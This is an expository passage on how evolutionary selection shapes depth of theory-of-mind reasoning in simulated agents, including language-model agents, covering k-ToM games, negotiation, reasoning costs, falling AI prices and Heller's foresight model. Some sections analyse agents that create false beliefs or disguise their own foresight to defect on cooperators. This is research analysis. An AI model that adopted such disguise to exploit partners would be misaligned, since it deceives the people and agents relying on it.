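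A 2-ToM agent works out which kind of opponent it faces by running one model of a 0-ToM opponent and another of a 1-ToM opponent, and assigning each a probability. Suppose both probabilities start at 50%, and the opponent has a 78% chance of going left under the 0-ToM model and a 30% chance under the 1-ToM model. If the opponent goes left, the probability that it is 0-ToM rises to 0.78/(0.78 + 0.30), or 72%. The agent also revises its estimates of the opponent's volatility and randomness, but mostly within the more likely model. A 4-ToM agent runs four models, three of which contain further models.

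### Hide-and-seek rewards the deepest type

Devaine and colleagues paired agents of five orders, from 0 to 4, in every combination. They ran each pairing 500 times, with 512 rounds per run, and used the average results as fitness in the replicator dynamics.

In hide-and-seek, every order won on average against every lower order. When 1-ToM played 0-ToM, 1-ToM predicted its opponent's moves very well, while 0-ToM was almost always wrong. In the population, 0-ToM died out first, then 1-ToM, and so on until only 4-ToM remained. This happened from all 128 starting mixtures tested.

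The gains shrank as the gap in depth grew, so a 4-ToM agent won less from a 0-ToM agent than a 1-ToM agent did. Devaine and colleagues call this an informational cost. A 1-ToM agent assumes that its opponent is 0-ToM. When that is true, it can use every move to estimate the opponent's volatility and randomness. A 4-ToM agent has to use the same moves to tell four kinds of opponent apart as well, so its predictions are less accurate.

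4-ToM still displaced the shallower types despite this disadvantage. In a zero-sum game, a type that beats every other grows until the others are gone, so the size of 4-ToM's gains affected only how fast it took over. Order 4 was the deepest available, so the simulation can't show whether order 5 would have beaten it.

The losers in these contests hold false beliefs that the winners' own moves caused. A hider that goes left twice leads the seeker to expect left, then wins by going right. This is deception in the functional sense, even though neither side states anything. But k-ToM agents choose each move only for its payoff in that round, so they don't go left now to mislead the seeker later. Selection for depth in this model therefore spreads skill at exploiting false beliefs, but whether it would also spread a tendency to create them deliberately is an open question.

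### Coordination keeps shallower types alive

The second game was battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. If they go to different events, each gets −1. If they go to the same one, the person who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 0.5.

Two 0-ToM agents fail to coordinate in this game, as do two 1-ToM agents. Agents of different orders do much better together and predict each other accurately. Two 2-ToM agents also do well, because they form different false beliefs. One concludes that its partner is 0-ToM and the other that its partner is 1-ToM, so they behave like a 1-ToM agent and a 2-ToM agent. Going beyond order 2 brings no advantage.

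1-ToM agents paired with deeper partners scored highest. Both partners lose the same amount when they fail to meet, so one can outscore the other only if they meet more often at its preferred event. The deeper agent evidently gives way more often.

0-ToM agents quickly disappeared from the population, and 1-ToM agents settled near one third of it. 2-ToM agents then slowly displaced 3-ToM and 4-ToM agents and approached two thirds. The two remaining types coexist because, as in Hawk-Dove, each does better when it is rare. An agent with a 1-ToM partner does better as 2-ToM than as 1-ToM, while an agent with a 2-ToM partner does better as 1-ToM than as 2-ToM. For the shares to balance at one third and two thirds, the first advantage must be twice the second. The defeat of 3-ToM and 4-ToM is less certain than the rest of this result, because pairs of agents at 2-ToM and above all scored about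 the same, so very small differences must have decided it.

Devaine and colleagues also simulated populations that played both games. When most games were hide-and-seek, 4-ToM agents dominated. Above a threshold share of coordination games, lower orders made up most of the population. The threshold fell as the games got longer, and with enough rounds most proportions of the two games led to the mixture of 1-ToM and 2-ToM. Doubling the payoffs for coordination would also lower the threshold. 0-ToM was never stable except in single-round games, where there is nothing to learn from.

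In this model, as in Mohlin's, shallow reasoners persist even without a penalty for thinking, and the model also gives a reason for depth to stay low. It fits people only roughly. Devaine and colleagues compare it with an estimate that about 20% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2, but agents of order 0 die out in their model.

### Rivals that don't model anyone

The researchers then added two types that do not model other agents. Nash players choose at random with the equilibrium probabilities. Reinforcement learners repeat whatever has worked before.

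Nash players were not stable under any combination of games and game lengths. The instability is mild in pure hide-and-seek, where a player who chooses at random breaks even against everyone, so its share should stay constant under the replicator rule. In coordination games, Nash players can lose share, because two of them average 0 in battle of the sexes, while a pair that always meets averages 1.25 each.

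Reinforcement learners survived only in games of up to about eight rounds, where they took a share of populations that 4-ToM agents would otherwise have dominated. A few moves don't provide enough evidence for the deeper agents to model an opponent well enough to gain a decisive advantage. Adding these two types did not change the threshold share of coordination games, or the mixture of orders 1 and 2 above it.

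### Where a third step added little

The benefit of deeper reasoning diminished sooner in the simulations in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013). The simulations used four zero-sum games, the simplest of which was rock-paper-scissors. Two others were variants with five actions. Each action loses to exactly one other in the "elemental" version and to two others in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock. In the fourth game, Limited Bidding, both players hold tokens numbered 1 to 5 and play one per round, and the higher token wins the round. Players have to plan ahead because they can use each token only once.

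The agents in this study make one prediction for each order of reasoning they are capable of, and keep a level of confidence in each. Suppose a first-order agent's opponent has mostly played rock, so the agent expects rock with 50% probability, paper with 30% and scissors with 20%. On that evidence alone, it would play paper. It then considers its own past moves, which would lead the opponent to expect it to play paper half the time and rock 40% of the time. The opponent's best response would be paper. If the agent is 90% confident in this reasoning, it raises its estimate of the probability of paper from 30% to 93% and plays scissors.

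If the prediction is right, the agent's confidence rises by an amount that depends on its learning speed. The agent gains confidence in a higher order only when that order is right and the lower orders are wrong, which keeps it from overestimating its opponent. De Weerd and colleagues matched each agent with an opponent one order below for 20 consecutive games (50 in Limited Bidding) and varied both players' learning speeds.

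| Game | Orders 1 and 2 against the order below | Order 3 against order 2 | Order 4 against order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Clear advantage | Small advantage | Faster learner wins |
| Elemental version | Clear advantage | Small advantage | Faster learner wins |
| Lizard-Spock version | Weaker advantage; order 2 must learn fast | Does well only if the opponent learns slowly | Very small advantage |
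| Limited Bidding | Clear advantage | Barely ahead | Usually a tie |

Rock-paper-scissors has only three actions, so orders beyond the second soon run out of new predictions to make. This limit doesn't seem to explain the result, because the elemental version has five actions and showed the same pattern. De Weerd and colleagues trace the problem to the second-order opponent's reactions. Both agents start by responding to each other's past moves. Each finds that first-order reasoning predicts the other well and adopts it, then does the same with second-order reasoning. At that point the second-order opponent can no longer predict the third-order agent, so it loses confidence in all its models and goes back to responding to past moves. When the third-order agent drops to first-order play to exploit this, the opponent recognises the change and becomes confident again. The opponent keeps changing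 its strategy, so the third-order agent never faces a stable one.

In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest game, agents seemed to gain more from remembering an opponent's past behaviour than from modelling its beliefs. In Limited Bidding, modelling brought benefits that memory could not.

### Why the two studies differ

Part of the difference arises because De Weerd and colleagues measured how much one agent wins from another and did not simulate a population. If deeper reasoning carried no fitness penalty, the third-order agents' narrow lead in rock-paper-scissors might have been enough to displace second-order agents in a population, at least at the learning speeds where they led.

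That can't be the whole explanation, because fourth-order agents had no general advantage over third-order ones in these games, while 4-ToM beat 3-ToM in hide-and-seek. The agents also learned differently. A k-ToM agent estimates how quickly its opponent adapts, whereas the agents of de Weerd and colleagues assume the opponent learns at the same speed as they do. A k-ToM agent also had 512 rounds to collect evidence. De Weerd and colleagues saw the same pattern when they extended their games to 100 rounds, but that is still far fewer. The number of actions probably isn't the cause, since hide-and-seek has only two.

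Neither study tested the other's learning rule, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters most. For agents that meet for a few dozen rounds and have only rough models of each other, two steps of reasoning seem to be the practical limit. The case for unlimited depth in competition depends on long contests and very good inference.

### Negotiation

Negotiators compete over the terms of a deal but share an interest in reaching one. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij studied this in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* using Colored Trails, a board game in which players trade the coloured chips they need to move toward a goal. Two "allocators" each make one offer to a "responder", who accepts the better offer or refuses both. A player earns 50 points for reaching the goal, or loses 10 for each step short of it.

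A zero-order allocator asks for the chips it needs and ignores what the responder wants. A first-order allocator makes only offers that the responder would accept, and assumes that its rival is zero-order. A second-order allocator expects its rival to think about the responder too. In one example, the second-order allocator could match the offer it expects from its rival, for a 50% chance of gaining 40 points, or offer the responder more and be confident of gaining 30. It makes the more generous offer, and the responder reaches her goal.

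Over 10,000 random boards, first-order allocators always outscored zero-order ones. Second-order allocators did better still when their rival also reasoned about others, but orders above the second brought diminishing benefits. Against a zero-order rival, first-order allocators outscored all the deeper ones. The allocators didn't learn from one board to the next, so the deeper ones never discovered that they were overestimating their rival.

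These allocators made only one offer each, so they also had no chance to influence what others believed about their goals. In a longer negotiation, every offer reveals something about what the bidder wants. An agent that reasons about its partner's beliefs could choose offers that make its goal clear or disguise it.

### Language-model agents that adapt to a partner

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested orders of reasoning in agents built on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each agent predicted its partner's action, using a fixed order of reasoning from 0 to 2, and then chose its own action. All the tasks were fully cooperative, with both partners receiving the same reward.

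In the simplest task, two agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds. Both earn 5 points when their choices differ and nothing when they match. Every game starts from a failed round. When agents could see only their partner's last move, pairs whose orders were one apart scored the maximum of 75, and all other pairs scored 0.

Suppose both agents have just chosen A. A zero-order agent expects its partner to choose A again, so it switches to B. A first-order agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. A pair with one agent of each kind therefore succeeds. Two zero-order agents both switch, and two first-order agents both stay, so these pairs fail every time. A second-order agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches, as a zero-order agent would.

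With only two actions, orders 0 and 2 behave identically, so the task shows only that partners need to act differently, not that they need to be one step apart in depth. Mu and colleagues also ran a version with three actions and more random model choices. In that version, pairs of order 0 and order 2 scored between 55 and 66, while pairs of order 1 and order 2, which should fit together well, scored between 47 and 70.

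To cope with unknown partners, the researchers built an adaptive agent that runs models of a zero-order, a first-order and a second-order partner and tracks how often each is wrong. The follow-the-leader version always uses the model with the fewest errors, while the Hedge version picks a model at random, favouring those with fewer errors. The researchers tested both versions in the A-or-B game, two navigation tasks on a grid, and Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen.

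| Task | Fixed orders one apart | Other fixed pairs | Adaptive agent with fixed partner | Two follow-the-leader agents | Two Hedge agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, last move visible (points, maximum 75) | 75 | 0 | 70–75 | 0 | 68 |
| A or B, totals of past moves visible (points, maximum 75) | 75 | 0–22 | 70–75 | 0 | 64 |
| Easier navigation (steps, limit 30) | 6 | 23–30 | 6–8 | 21 | 8 |
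| Harder navigation (steps, limit 30) | 7–8 | 30 | 7–11 | 27 | 9 |
| Overcooked (steps, limit 100) | 44–51 | 84–100 | 44–58 | 51 | 51 |

The adaptive agents did nearly as well with each fixed partner as the fixed agent best suited to that partner. Two follow-the-leader agents usually failed when paired with each other, because each kept adjusting to the other in the same way. The randomness in Hedge's choices broke this pattern.

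Adapting helped less with a wider range of partners. When the researchers paired different kinds of agents in Overcooked, including some that don't use language models, the adaptive agents needed 48 or 49 steps on average, while agents with a fixed order needed 56 to 65. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which had no explicit model of its partner's reasoning, also needed only 49.

These experiments test performance but not selection, since no agent was copied or replaced according to its score. Partners also always shared the same reward, so neither could gain by misleading the other. The scores can still serve as payoffs in the replicator dynamics. Suppose zero-order, first-order and adaptive agents meet at random in the A-or-B game and see only the last move. If the adaptive agents use follow-the-leader, each type settles at about a third of the population, because adaptive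 agents do badly when they often meet each other. If they use Hedge, adaptive agents settle at about 91% of the population. The 91% figure depends on score differences of only two or three points, so another set of runs could change it considerably.

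## What each further step of reasoning costs

Most of the models so far put no penalty on deeper reasoning. For an agent built on a language model, each further layer of reasoning about what a rival expects takes more tokens and adds another chance to make a mistake that later layers build on. These mistakes turn out to limit depth more dependably than computation does, though computation is the more obvious constraint.

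### Tricksters, suckers and the price of skill

*Costly Predation and the Distribution of Competence* (Conlisk, 2001) models a population whose members prey on one another and incur a cost to become competent at it. Competence here can be read as depth of reasoning. In one example, "tricksters" and "suckers" coexist in the long run, though levels can also coexist without any cost, as they do in Hawk-Dove. A more surprising result is that when several levels coexist in a symmetric zero-sum game, raising the cost of one level does not change its share of the population.

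Suppose there are three levels. Each wins 1 from any lower level and breaks even against its own. Level 0 costs nothing per encounter, level 1 costs 0.5 and level 2 costs 1.2. If $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are their shares, the average payoffs are

$$\text{Level 0: } -x_1 - x_2, \qquad \text{Level 1: } x_0 - x_2 - 0.5, \qquad \text{Level 2: } x_0 + x_1 - 1.2.$$

All three equal −0.7 when the shares are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If the cost of level 2 rises to 1.3, the balance moves to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so level 2 still has half the population.

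This is because level 2's share depends on how levels 0 and 1 compare. Level 1's reasoning cost is 0.5 higher than level 0's. It scores 1 more than level 0 against opponents at levels 0 and 1, but no more against level 2, which beats them both. The two can therefore do equally well only if half of all opponents are at levels 0 and 1, which leaves the other half at level 2. Level 2's higher cost instead changes the split between levels 0 and 1. Its cost is now 0.8 above level 1's, and it outscores level 1 only against levels 1 and 2, so those two must make up 80% of the population. The higher cost therefore reduces level 0's share, to 20%.

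The general proof is short. Let *A* be the matrix whose entry $a_{ij}$ is what level *i* wins from level *j*. Because the game is zero-sum, $a_{ij} = -a_{ji}$, and it follows that $y \cdot Ay = 0$ for any vector *y*, since the terms cancel in pairs. Let *x* be the shares, *c* the costs, and *v* the payoff after costs, which must be the same for every level in a stable mixture. Then

$$Ax = c + v\mathbf{1},$$

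where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. If the costs change by $dc$, the shares and the common payoff adjust by $dx$ and $dv$. Subtracting the old equation from the new one gives

$$A\,dx = dc + dv\,\mathbf{1}.$$

Now multiply both sides by $dx$. The left side becomes $dx \cdot A\,dx$, which is 0. On the right, $dx \cdot \mathbf{1}$ is also 0, because the shares always add up to 1 and so their changes cancel out. This leaves

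$$dx \cdot dc = 0.$$

If only one level's cost has changed, the change in its share times the change in its cost is 0, so its share can't have changed. If the costs of several levels rise by the same amount, their combined share stays the same, although the split among them may change.

The proof assumes that every level is still present after the change. In the example, this holds only while level 2 costs between 1 and 1.5.

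| Cost of level 2 | Share at level 0 | Share at level 1 | Share at level 2 | Payoff to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 100% | −0.9 |
| 1.1 | 40% | 10% | 50% | −0.6 |
| 1.2 | 30% | 20% | 50% | −0.7 |
| 1.3 | 20% | 30% | 50% | −0.8 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 100% | 0 | −0.5 |

The deepest level of reasoning takes over when the cost of depth is below 1. Every agent then bears that cost but gains nothing from it, because its opponents reason just as deeply. At a cost of 0.9, each agent loses 0.9 per encounter, while a population without any costly reasoning would break even. Lowering the cost can also leave agents worse off, since a drop from 1.1 to 0.9 raises every agent's loss by 50%.

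Under selection, the population cycles around the mixed state instead of settling on it. Among level-0 agents, level 1 spreads. Among level-1 agents, level 2 spreads, because it earns −0.2 and they earn −0.5. Among level-2 agents, level 0 spreads again, because it loses 1 in every encounter, while they give up 1.2 to avoid that loss. In continuous replicator dynamics, the cycles repeat indefinitely, and the average shares over each full cycle equal the mixed state. With separate generations, the cycles slowly widen. The population at any one moment could therefore be mostly suckers or mostly tricksters, and Conlisk's result describes the average over a long period.

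When the game isn't zero-sum, costs have the more ordinary effect of discouraging deeper reasoning. If level 2 costs 0.3 more than level 1 in the earlier Hawk-Dove example, its share falls from a third to 23%, and everyone earns 0.77 instead of 0.67 because there are fewer fights. In the Traveler's Dilemma, a newcomer who reasons one step further than level-1 residents gains only 0.2, so a charge of 0.25 per step would keep the population at level 1. Agents there would keep 3.75 each, but without the charge their earnings would fall to 0.

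### What falling prices imply

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

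If all the costs in the three-level example fell 13-fold a year, the cost of level 2 would drop from 1.2 to below 1 in less than four weeks. Level 2's share would rise gradually from 50% to 58%, then level 2 would take over completely. Prices fell only 7- to 10-fold a year on puzzles based on games, which are probably the closest of these benchmarks to modelling an opponent. That slower decline would delay the takeover by about a week at most.

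There might be even less warning in practice. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when AI has only just reached that level, by 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If only the newest models can reason deeply, deep reasoning will get cheaper faster than shallow reasoning. In the example, if only the cost of level 2 fell, its share would stay at exactly half and the number of suckers would rise until the cost reached 1. Someone who tracked only the share of deep reasoners would see no change before the takeover.

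After the takeover, the waste shrinks as the price falls. If the price fell 13-fold in a year, the cost of level 2 would drop to 0.09. But lower prices also make deeper levels affordable, and how many depends on how quickly the cost grows with depth. If models inside models are counted, a k-ToM agent of order 1 runs one model of its opponent, order 2 runs three, order 3 seven and order 4 fifteen. If the cost is proportional to the number of models, each order costs about twice as much as the one before, so with a 13-fold fall in price each year, the same budget covers three or four more orders a year. If each step instead adds the same amount, the same budget covers 13 times as many steps.

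These calculations use benchmark prices, which Roodman and Bye call an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. One of their readers objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the price decline may be a subsidy. Agents' owners pay the subsidised price for as long as it lasts, so the subsidy matters less for selection than how the price compares with the stakes. An agent negotiating a $10,000 contract can already afford many layers of reasoning, while one that earns a fraction of a cent per sale may not be able to afford a second layer. If the first acceptable bid wins, an agent that thinks longer loses business however little the tokens cost.

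### Errors that build on each other

Lower prices don't help an agent that reasons badly. Tom Lenaerts, Marco Saponara and their colleagues have studied the effect of errors in the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns with a pot that starts at 0.5. On each turn, a player can either end the game by taking 80% of the pot and leaving the other player 20%, or pass, which doubles the pot and gives the other player the next turn. In the six-step version, player 2 makes the last decision. If player 2 passes, the pot doubles once more and player 1 gets 80% of it.

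At the sixth step, player 2 gets 12.8 by taking and 6.4 by passing, so player 2 should take. Player 1 can foresee this and should take at the fifth step, getting 6.4 instead of 3.2. The same argument applies at every earlier step, so a perfectly rational player 1 takes immediately and gets 0.4. People rarely take immediately, and most experimental games end between one third and two thirds of the way through.

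*Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* treats this backward argument as level-k reasoning, in which a level-0 agent aims for its own largest payoff without considering the other player. If no agent makes mistakes and each plays both roles equally often, the payoffs are as follows.

| Steps of reasoning | As player 1, takes at step | As player 2, takes at step | Payoff among its own kind | Payoff to a newcomer one step deeper |
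|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 6 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | – |

This is the same undercutting race as in the Traveler's Dilemma. A newcomer who thinks one step further earns 20% more than the residents, but once everyone does the same, they all earn half as much as before.

Errors can erase most of the advantage of reasoning a step further. In this model, an agent picks the wrong response at each step of reasoning with probability ε, and the next step starts from that wrong answer. When ε is 0.19, the chance of reasoning without any error is 81% for one step, 66% for two and 35% for five. When ε is 0.06, those chances are 94%, 88% and 73%. Among level-0 residents who earn 8, an agent that reasons one step ahead would earn 9.6, or 20% more, if it made no mistakes, but it earns only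 about 8.3 when ε is 0.19.

The simulated population had 100 agents, which were more likely to copy others with higher payoffs. Some reasoned without bias, so their errors could lead to any step of the game. Optimists erred only towards taking later, and pessimists only towards taking earlier. The population could also include agents that didn't reason and agents that always took as soon as they could. Under strong selection with ε at 0.19, optimists with one step of reasoning took over. With ε at 0.06, agents with two steps of reasoning made up 60% to 68% of the population, and optimists made up more than 60%.

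Optimists make as many mistakes as unbiased reasoners, but their mistakes lose them less. If player 1 reasons one step ahead and faces a level-0 opponent, the best choice is to take at the fifth step, for 6.4. Passing there by mistake still brings 3.2, while taking at the first step by mistake brings only 0.4. At the higher error rate, a one-step optimist averages 8.7 among level-0 agents, compared with 8.3 for an unbiased one. The advantage depends on how fast the pot grows. In a four-step game, the three kinds of reasoner did about equally well. In an eight-step game, optimists made up more than half of the population at any ε between 0.05 and 0.2. When errors were much more frequent than that, all reasoning was harmful, and agents that didn't reason spread.

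Agents that don't reason can also survive alongside the optimists by profiting from their mistakes. With ε at 0.186, its value before rounding, a level-0 agent earns 5.5 on average in a population of one-step optimists, who earn 5.0 among themselves. As player 1 it always passes, so it collects 25.6 whenever an optimist mistakenly passes at the last step. Under the replicator dynamics, the population settles at about 60% optimists and 40% non-reasoners. The result that optimists take over comes from an approximation that excludes such lasting mixtures, because it assumes new types appear so rarely that one type always displaces the other before the next arrives. The 60/40 split is probably the better guide for a large population in which several types are always present.

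### How far the result depends on the model

Fitting the model to human experiments gave an ε of 0.19 for a Japanese experiment and 0.06 for an American one. But the 60% to 68% figure for two-step reasoning assumes much stronger selection than the American data suggest. At the selection strength that fits the American data, one-step optimists were the most common type, at only about 18% of the population. They made up about 51% in the fit to the Japanese data.

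*Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier model from the group, which also gave an error rate of about 0.19, for a four-step game, but in which two steps of reasoning were the most common. In this model, an agent inherits a number of reasoning steps and a belief about when others will take. For example, an agent that believes others take from step 3 onwards would plan to take at step 2 after one step of reasoning, and at step 1 after two. An error moves the answer one step earlier or later, whereas in the later model an error by an unbiased agent can lead to any step of the game. An error rate of 0.19 therefore doesn't mean the same thing in the two models.

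Beliefs and reasoning depth evolved together. Agents that reasoned tended to start from the belief that others would pass for a long time, then reasoned their way to taking earlier than that belief alone would suggest. Under strong selection, the most successful type expected others always to pass and reasoned three steps back from there. When Lenaerts and colleagues penalized each step of reasoning, the pattern of beliefs changed only once the penalty became excessive.

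The result was less robust to changes in how agents reason. In the main version, an agent keeps its earlier conclusion unless taking the pot one step earlier would raise its payoff. Without this inertia, the model fit the human data best with zero or one step of reasoning, and strong selection produced a population that always took the pot immediately. The outcome also changed when the pot stayed the same size throughout the game. Agents that took it early without reasoning then dominated, because waiting could no longer lead to a larger pot.

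A rival explanation for passing is generosity. In *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had more than 300 people play a six-step Centipede Game twice. Passing to the end left both players with nothing for about half of the participants and split the pot equally for the rest. The equal split raised the chance of reaching the end by about 24 percentage points. People who departed from the rational strategy tended to care more about others' payoffs in a separate task, while scores on a test of reflective thinking didn't predict how they played. If people pass partly out of generosity, fitting a model of purely selfish agents may misclassify that generosity as error or optimism. The fitted values of ε are then unreliable estimates of how often people reason badly, and they can't stand in for a language model's error rate.

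Optimism in these models also has little to do with deception. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning* mentions the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. In the simulations, optimism spreads even though it has no effect on what anyone else believes. In a later summary for *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, the group warns that people may perceive such behaviour by AI systems as deceptive. An agent that passes twice and then takes could give that impression. But the simulated agents never revise their beliefs during a game, so passing can't gain a selective advantage by misleading them.

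### Would more accurate models reason more deeply?

In the 2025 model, reducing the error rate ε from 0.19 to 0.06 raised the most common depth from one step to two. Further gains in accuracy might keep raising it, but every agent in the model has the same error rate, whereas a new AI model may enter a market full of less accurate rivals.

Suppose an agent that never makes mistakes joins the population of 60% one-step optimists and 40% non-reasoners, who earn about 6.5 each. If it reasons one step ahead, its accuracy raises its earnings to 6.9. If it reasons two steps ahead, it earns only 4.8, because it takes at the fourth step, when most opponents would have let the pot grow further. A second step of reasoning would begin to help only after accurate one-step reasoners had become common.

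Deeper reasoning also loses its advantage when agents make almost no errors. With no errors, an agent that reasons five steps back takes at the first opportunity, and so does one simply instructed to do so. Lenaerts and colleagues found that all levels were about equally common when errors were close to zero. Higher error rates generally favoured fewer steps, but not in every contest. An agent that always takes at once, without reasoning, had the advantage over the optimistic three-step reasoner at error rates up to 0.12, but the three-step reasoner had the advantage above that. The group's 2026 summary reports that reasoning is deepest within a limited range of error rates.

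Cheaper computation could also make reasoning more accurate. An agent with an error rate of 0.19 per step could repeat each step five times and accept the majority answer. If the errors were independent, this would cut the error rate to about 0.05, and after a year in which prices fell 13-fold, the five attempts would cost less than one did before. The method would help much less if a model made the same error about its rival each time, because the majority answer would contain that error too.

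## When agents can see how others reason

Observability, the probability that an agent can see how its opponent reasons, affects which depths of reasoning survive. In pure competition, an agent should usually hide its limits, because an opponent that can see them has less to guess. But when both sides can gain from cooperating, an agent may earn more if others can see that it doesn't look far ahead.

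### The advantage of looking less far ahead

*Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) models a population that plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of uncertain length. In each round, two cooperators get *A* each and two defectors get 1 each. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets *A* + 1, and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore adds 1 to an agent's payoff for that round, whatever the other agent does.

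Agents differ in foresight. A one-step agent learns that the game is ending only when it reaches the last round, while a three-step agent learns this with three rounds left. Foresight is related to reasoning depth but distinct from it. As in the Centipede Game, an agent that knows the end is near has to work out when its opponent will defect. Before play starts, each agent has a probability *p* of seeing its opponent's foresight, for example from the opponent's past behaviour.

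Until they learn that the end is near, all agents follow a rule called Pavlov. They cooperate in the first round, and after that they defect only if the two players acted differently in the previous round. After learning that the end is near, one-step agents defect in the last round, and three-step agents defect in the last two. In the third-last round, a three-step agent defects if it has seen that its opponent is also a three-step agent. It cooperates if the opponent is a one-step agent or if it doesn't know the opponent's type.

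Suppose *A* is 5. A three-step agent that cooperates with a one-step agent in the third-last round gets 5, then defects in the next round and gets 6, for a total of 11. If it defected in the third-last round instead, it would get 6, but the one-step agent would respond by defecting, so the next round would bring only 1, for a total of 7. Waiting pays off because the one-step agent will still cooperate in the next round. A three-step opponent would defect in that round anyway, so the agent has no reason to wait. An agent that others can see is short-sighted therefore gets an extra round of cooperation.

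If *p* is 0.5, the average payoffs over the third-last and second-last rounds are as follows.

| Payoff to | against a one-step agent | against a three-step agent |
|---|---|---|
| One-step agent | 10 | 5 |
| Three-step agent | 11 | 4 |

The 4 is an average over four equally likely cases. Two three-step agents get 6 each if neither has seen the other's foresight, and 2 each if both have. If only one has, it gets 7 and the other gets 1.

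As in Hawk-Dove, each type does better when it is rare. Three-step agents earn 1 more than one-step agents against a one-step opponent. Against a three-step opponent, they earn $A + 1 - p(A-1)$ while one-step agents earn *A*, so they fall behind by $p(A-1) - 1$. If *x* is the share of one-step agents, the two types do equally well when

$$x = (1-x)\,\bigl[p(A-1) - 1\bigr], \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = 1 - \frac{1}{p(A-1)}.$$

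With *A* = 5 and *p* = 0.5, the share is one half, and both types average 7.5 over the two rounds. The formula matches Heller's when foresight carries no penalty. If three-step foresight lowers an agent's payoff by *c*, the numerator becomes 1 − *c*, so a penalty of 0.1 would raise the one-step share to 55%. Greater visibility also raises the one-step share, which reaches two thirds at *p* = 0.75 without a penalty.

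A two-step agent entering the half-and-half population would average only 7.25, because three-step agents that recognise it defect against it early, as they do against each other, and it can't defect early itself. Agents that see more than three steps ahead behave like three-step agents in this population. They can make up part of the three-step half if their extra foresight doesn't lower their score, but they die out if it lowers it at all.

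The mixture limits the damage from foresight to the last few rounds. In a 50-round game with *A* = 5, agents average 243.5 points. They would average 246 if everyone looked one step ahead, and 50 if everyone always defected.

### Too little or too much visibility

When foresight is free, this balance requires

$$\frac{A}{(A-1)^2} < p < \frac{A-1}{A}.$$

For *A* = 5, *p* must lie between about 0.31 and 0.8. The range widens as cooperation becomes more valuable, and no value of *p* works if *A* is below about 3.15.

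When *p* is low, opponents rarely recognise a one-step agent, so its short-sightedness seldom helps it. At *p* = 0.25 or below, three-step agents do at least as well as one-step agents against both types. Between 0.25 and 0.31, the formula gives a positive share of one-step agents, but below 20%. With so few of them, a three-step agent that doesn't know its opponent's foresight does better by defecting in the third-last round, so the balance no longer holds.

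When *p* is high, agents are in an arms race to defect earlier. Suppose a four-step agent sees that its opponent is a three-step agent. It can defect with four rounds left, or wait one more round, hoping that its opponent hasn't recognised it. Above *p* = 0.8, the opponent probably has recognised it, so waiting no longer makes sense. Agents with more foresight then gain by defecting even earlier.

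Heller points out that the evolutionary models of Stahl, Stennek and Mohlin correspond to a *p* of 0 or 1. They leave out the values in between, where visible short-sightedness is most useful.

### Other stable outcomes

The mixture of one-step and three-step agents isn't the only stable outcome. A population of one-step agents that always defect is also stable. So, for any level of foresight, is a population that keeps repeating a fixed cycle of cooperation and defection. (Stability here is slightly weaker than evolutionary stability in the usual sense, which repeated games rarely allow because many strategies differ only in situations that never arise. Heller's version assumes that agents occasionally make mistakes.)

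Heller's uniqueness result covers only populations whose members cooperate as long as the end of the game is far off and nobody has defected. All stable populations of this kind have the same mixture of one-step and three-step agents and behave in the same way, provided that games are long on average, *A* is above 3, *p* is below 1, each further step of foresight carries a payoff penalty of less than 1, and four-step foresight carries a penalty of less than 1/*A*. Outside the range of *p*, no stable population of this kind exists.

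The argument for setting the other outcomes aside is that they are fragile when games are long. If a game continues after each round with probability δ, newcomers that play Pavlov can displace a population of defectors once the newcomers' share exceeds (1 − δ)/(*A* − 1). With *A* = 5 and δ = 0.99, this threshold is only 0.25% of the population. Heller shows that the populations with fixed cycles are similarly fragile, but only conjectures that this holds more generally.

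### Pretending to be short-sighted

The basic model assumes that what agents see of each other's foresight is accurate. Heller shows that if agents could display any level of foresight without penalty, the only equilibrium would be for everyone to defect in every round. An agent with long foresight could pass for a short-sighted one, cooperate for as long as the others normally do, and then defect just before they would.

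Cooperation can survive if disguising foresight takes effort. In a variant that Heller sketches, agents can put effort into disguising their own foresight and seeing through others' disguises. The stable population again contains one-step and three-step agents. One-step agents make no effort, because they already benefit from looking short-sighted. Every three-step agent puts effort into passing for a one-step agent. If this effort lowers their payoff by 0.1 and they still recognise each other half the time, three-step agents make up 45% of the population when *A* is 5.

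In this variant, deception and foresight spread together. The result holds only if opponents still see through the disguise often enough, and if disguising and detecting cost less than the deeper agents gain by defecting early. (Agents can also fake their preferences, which raises different problems.)

### Programs that read each other

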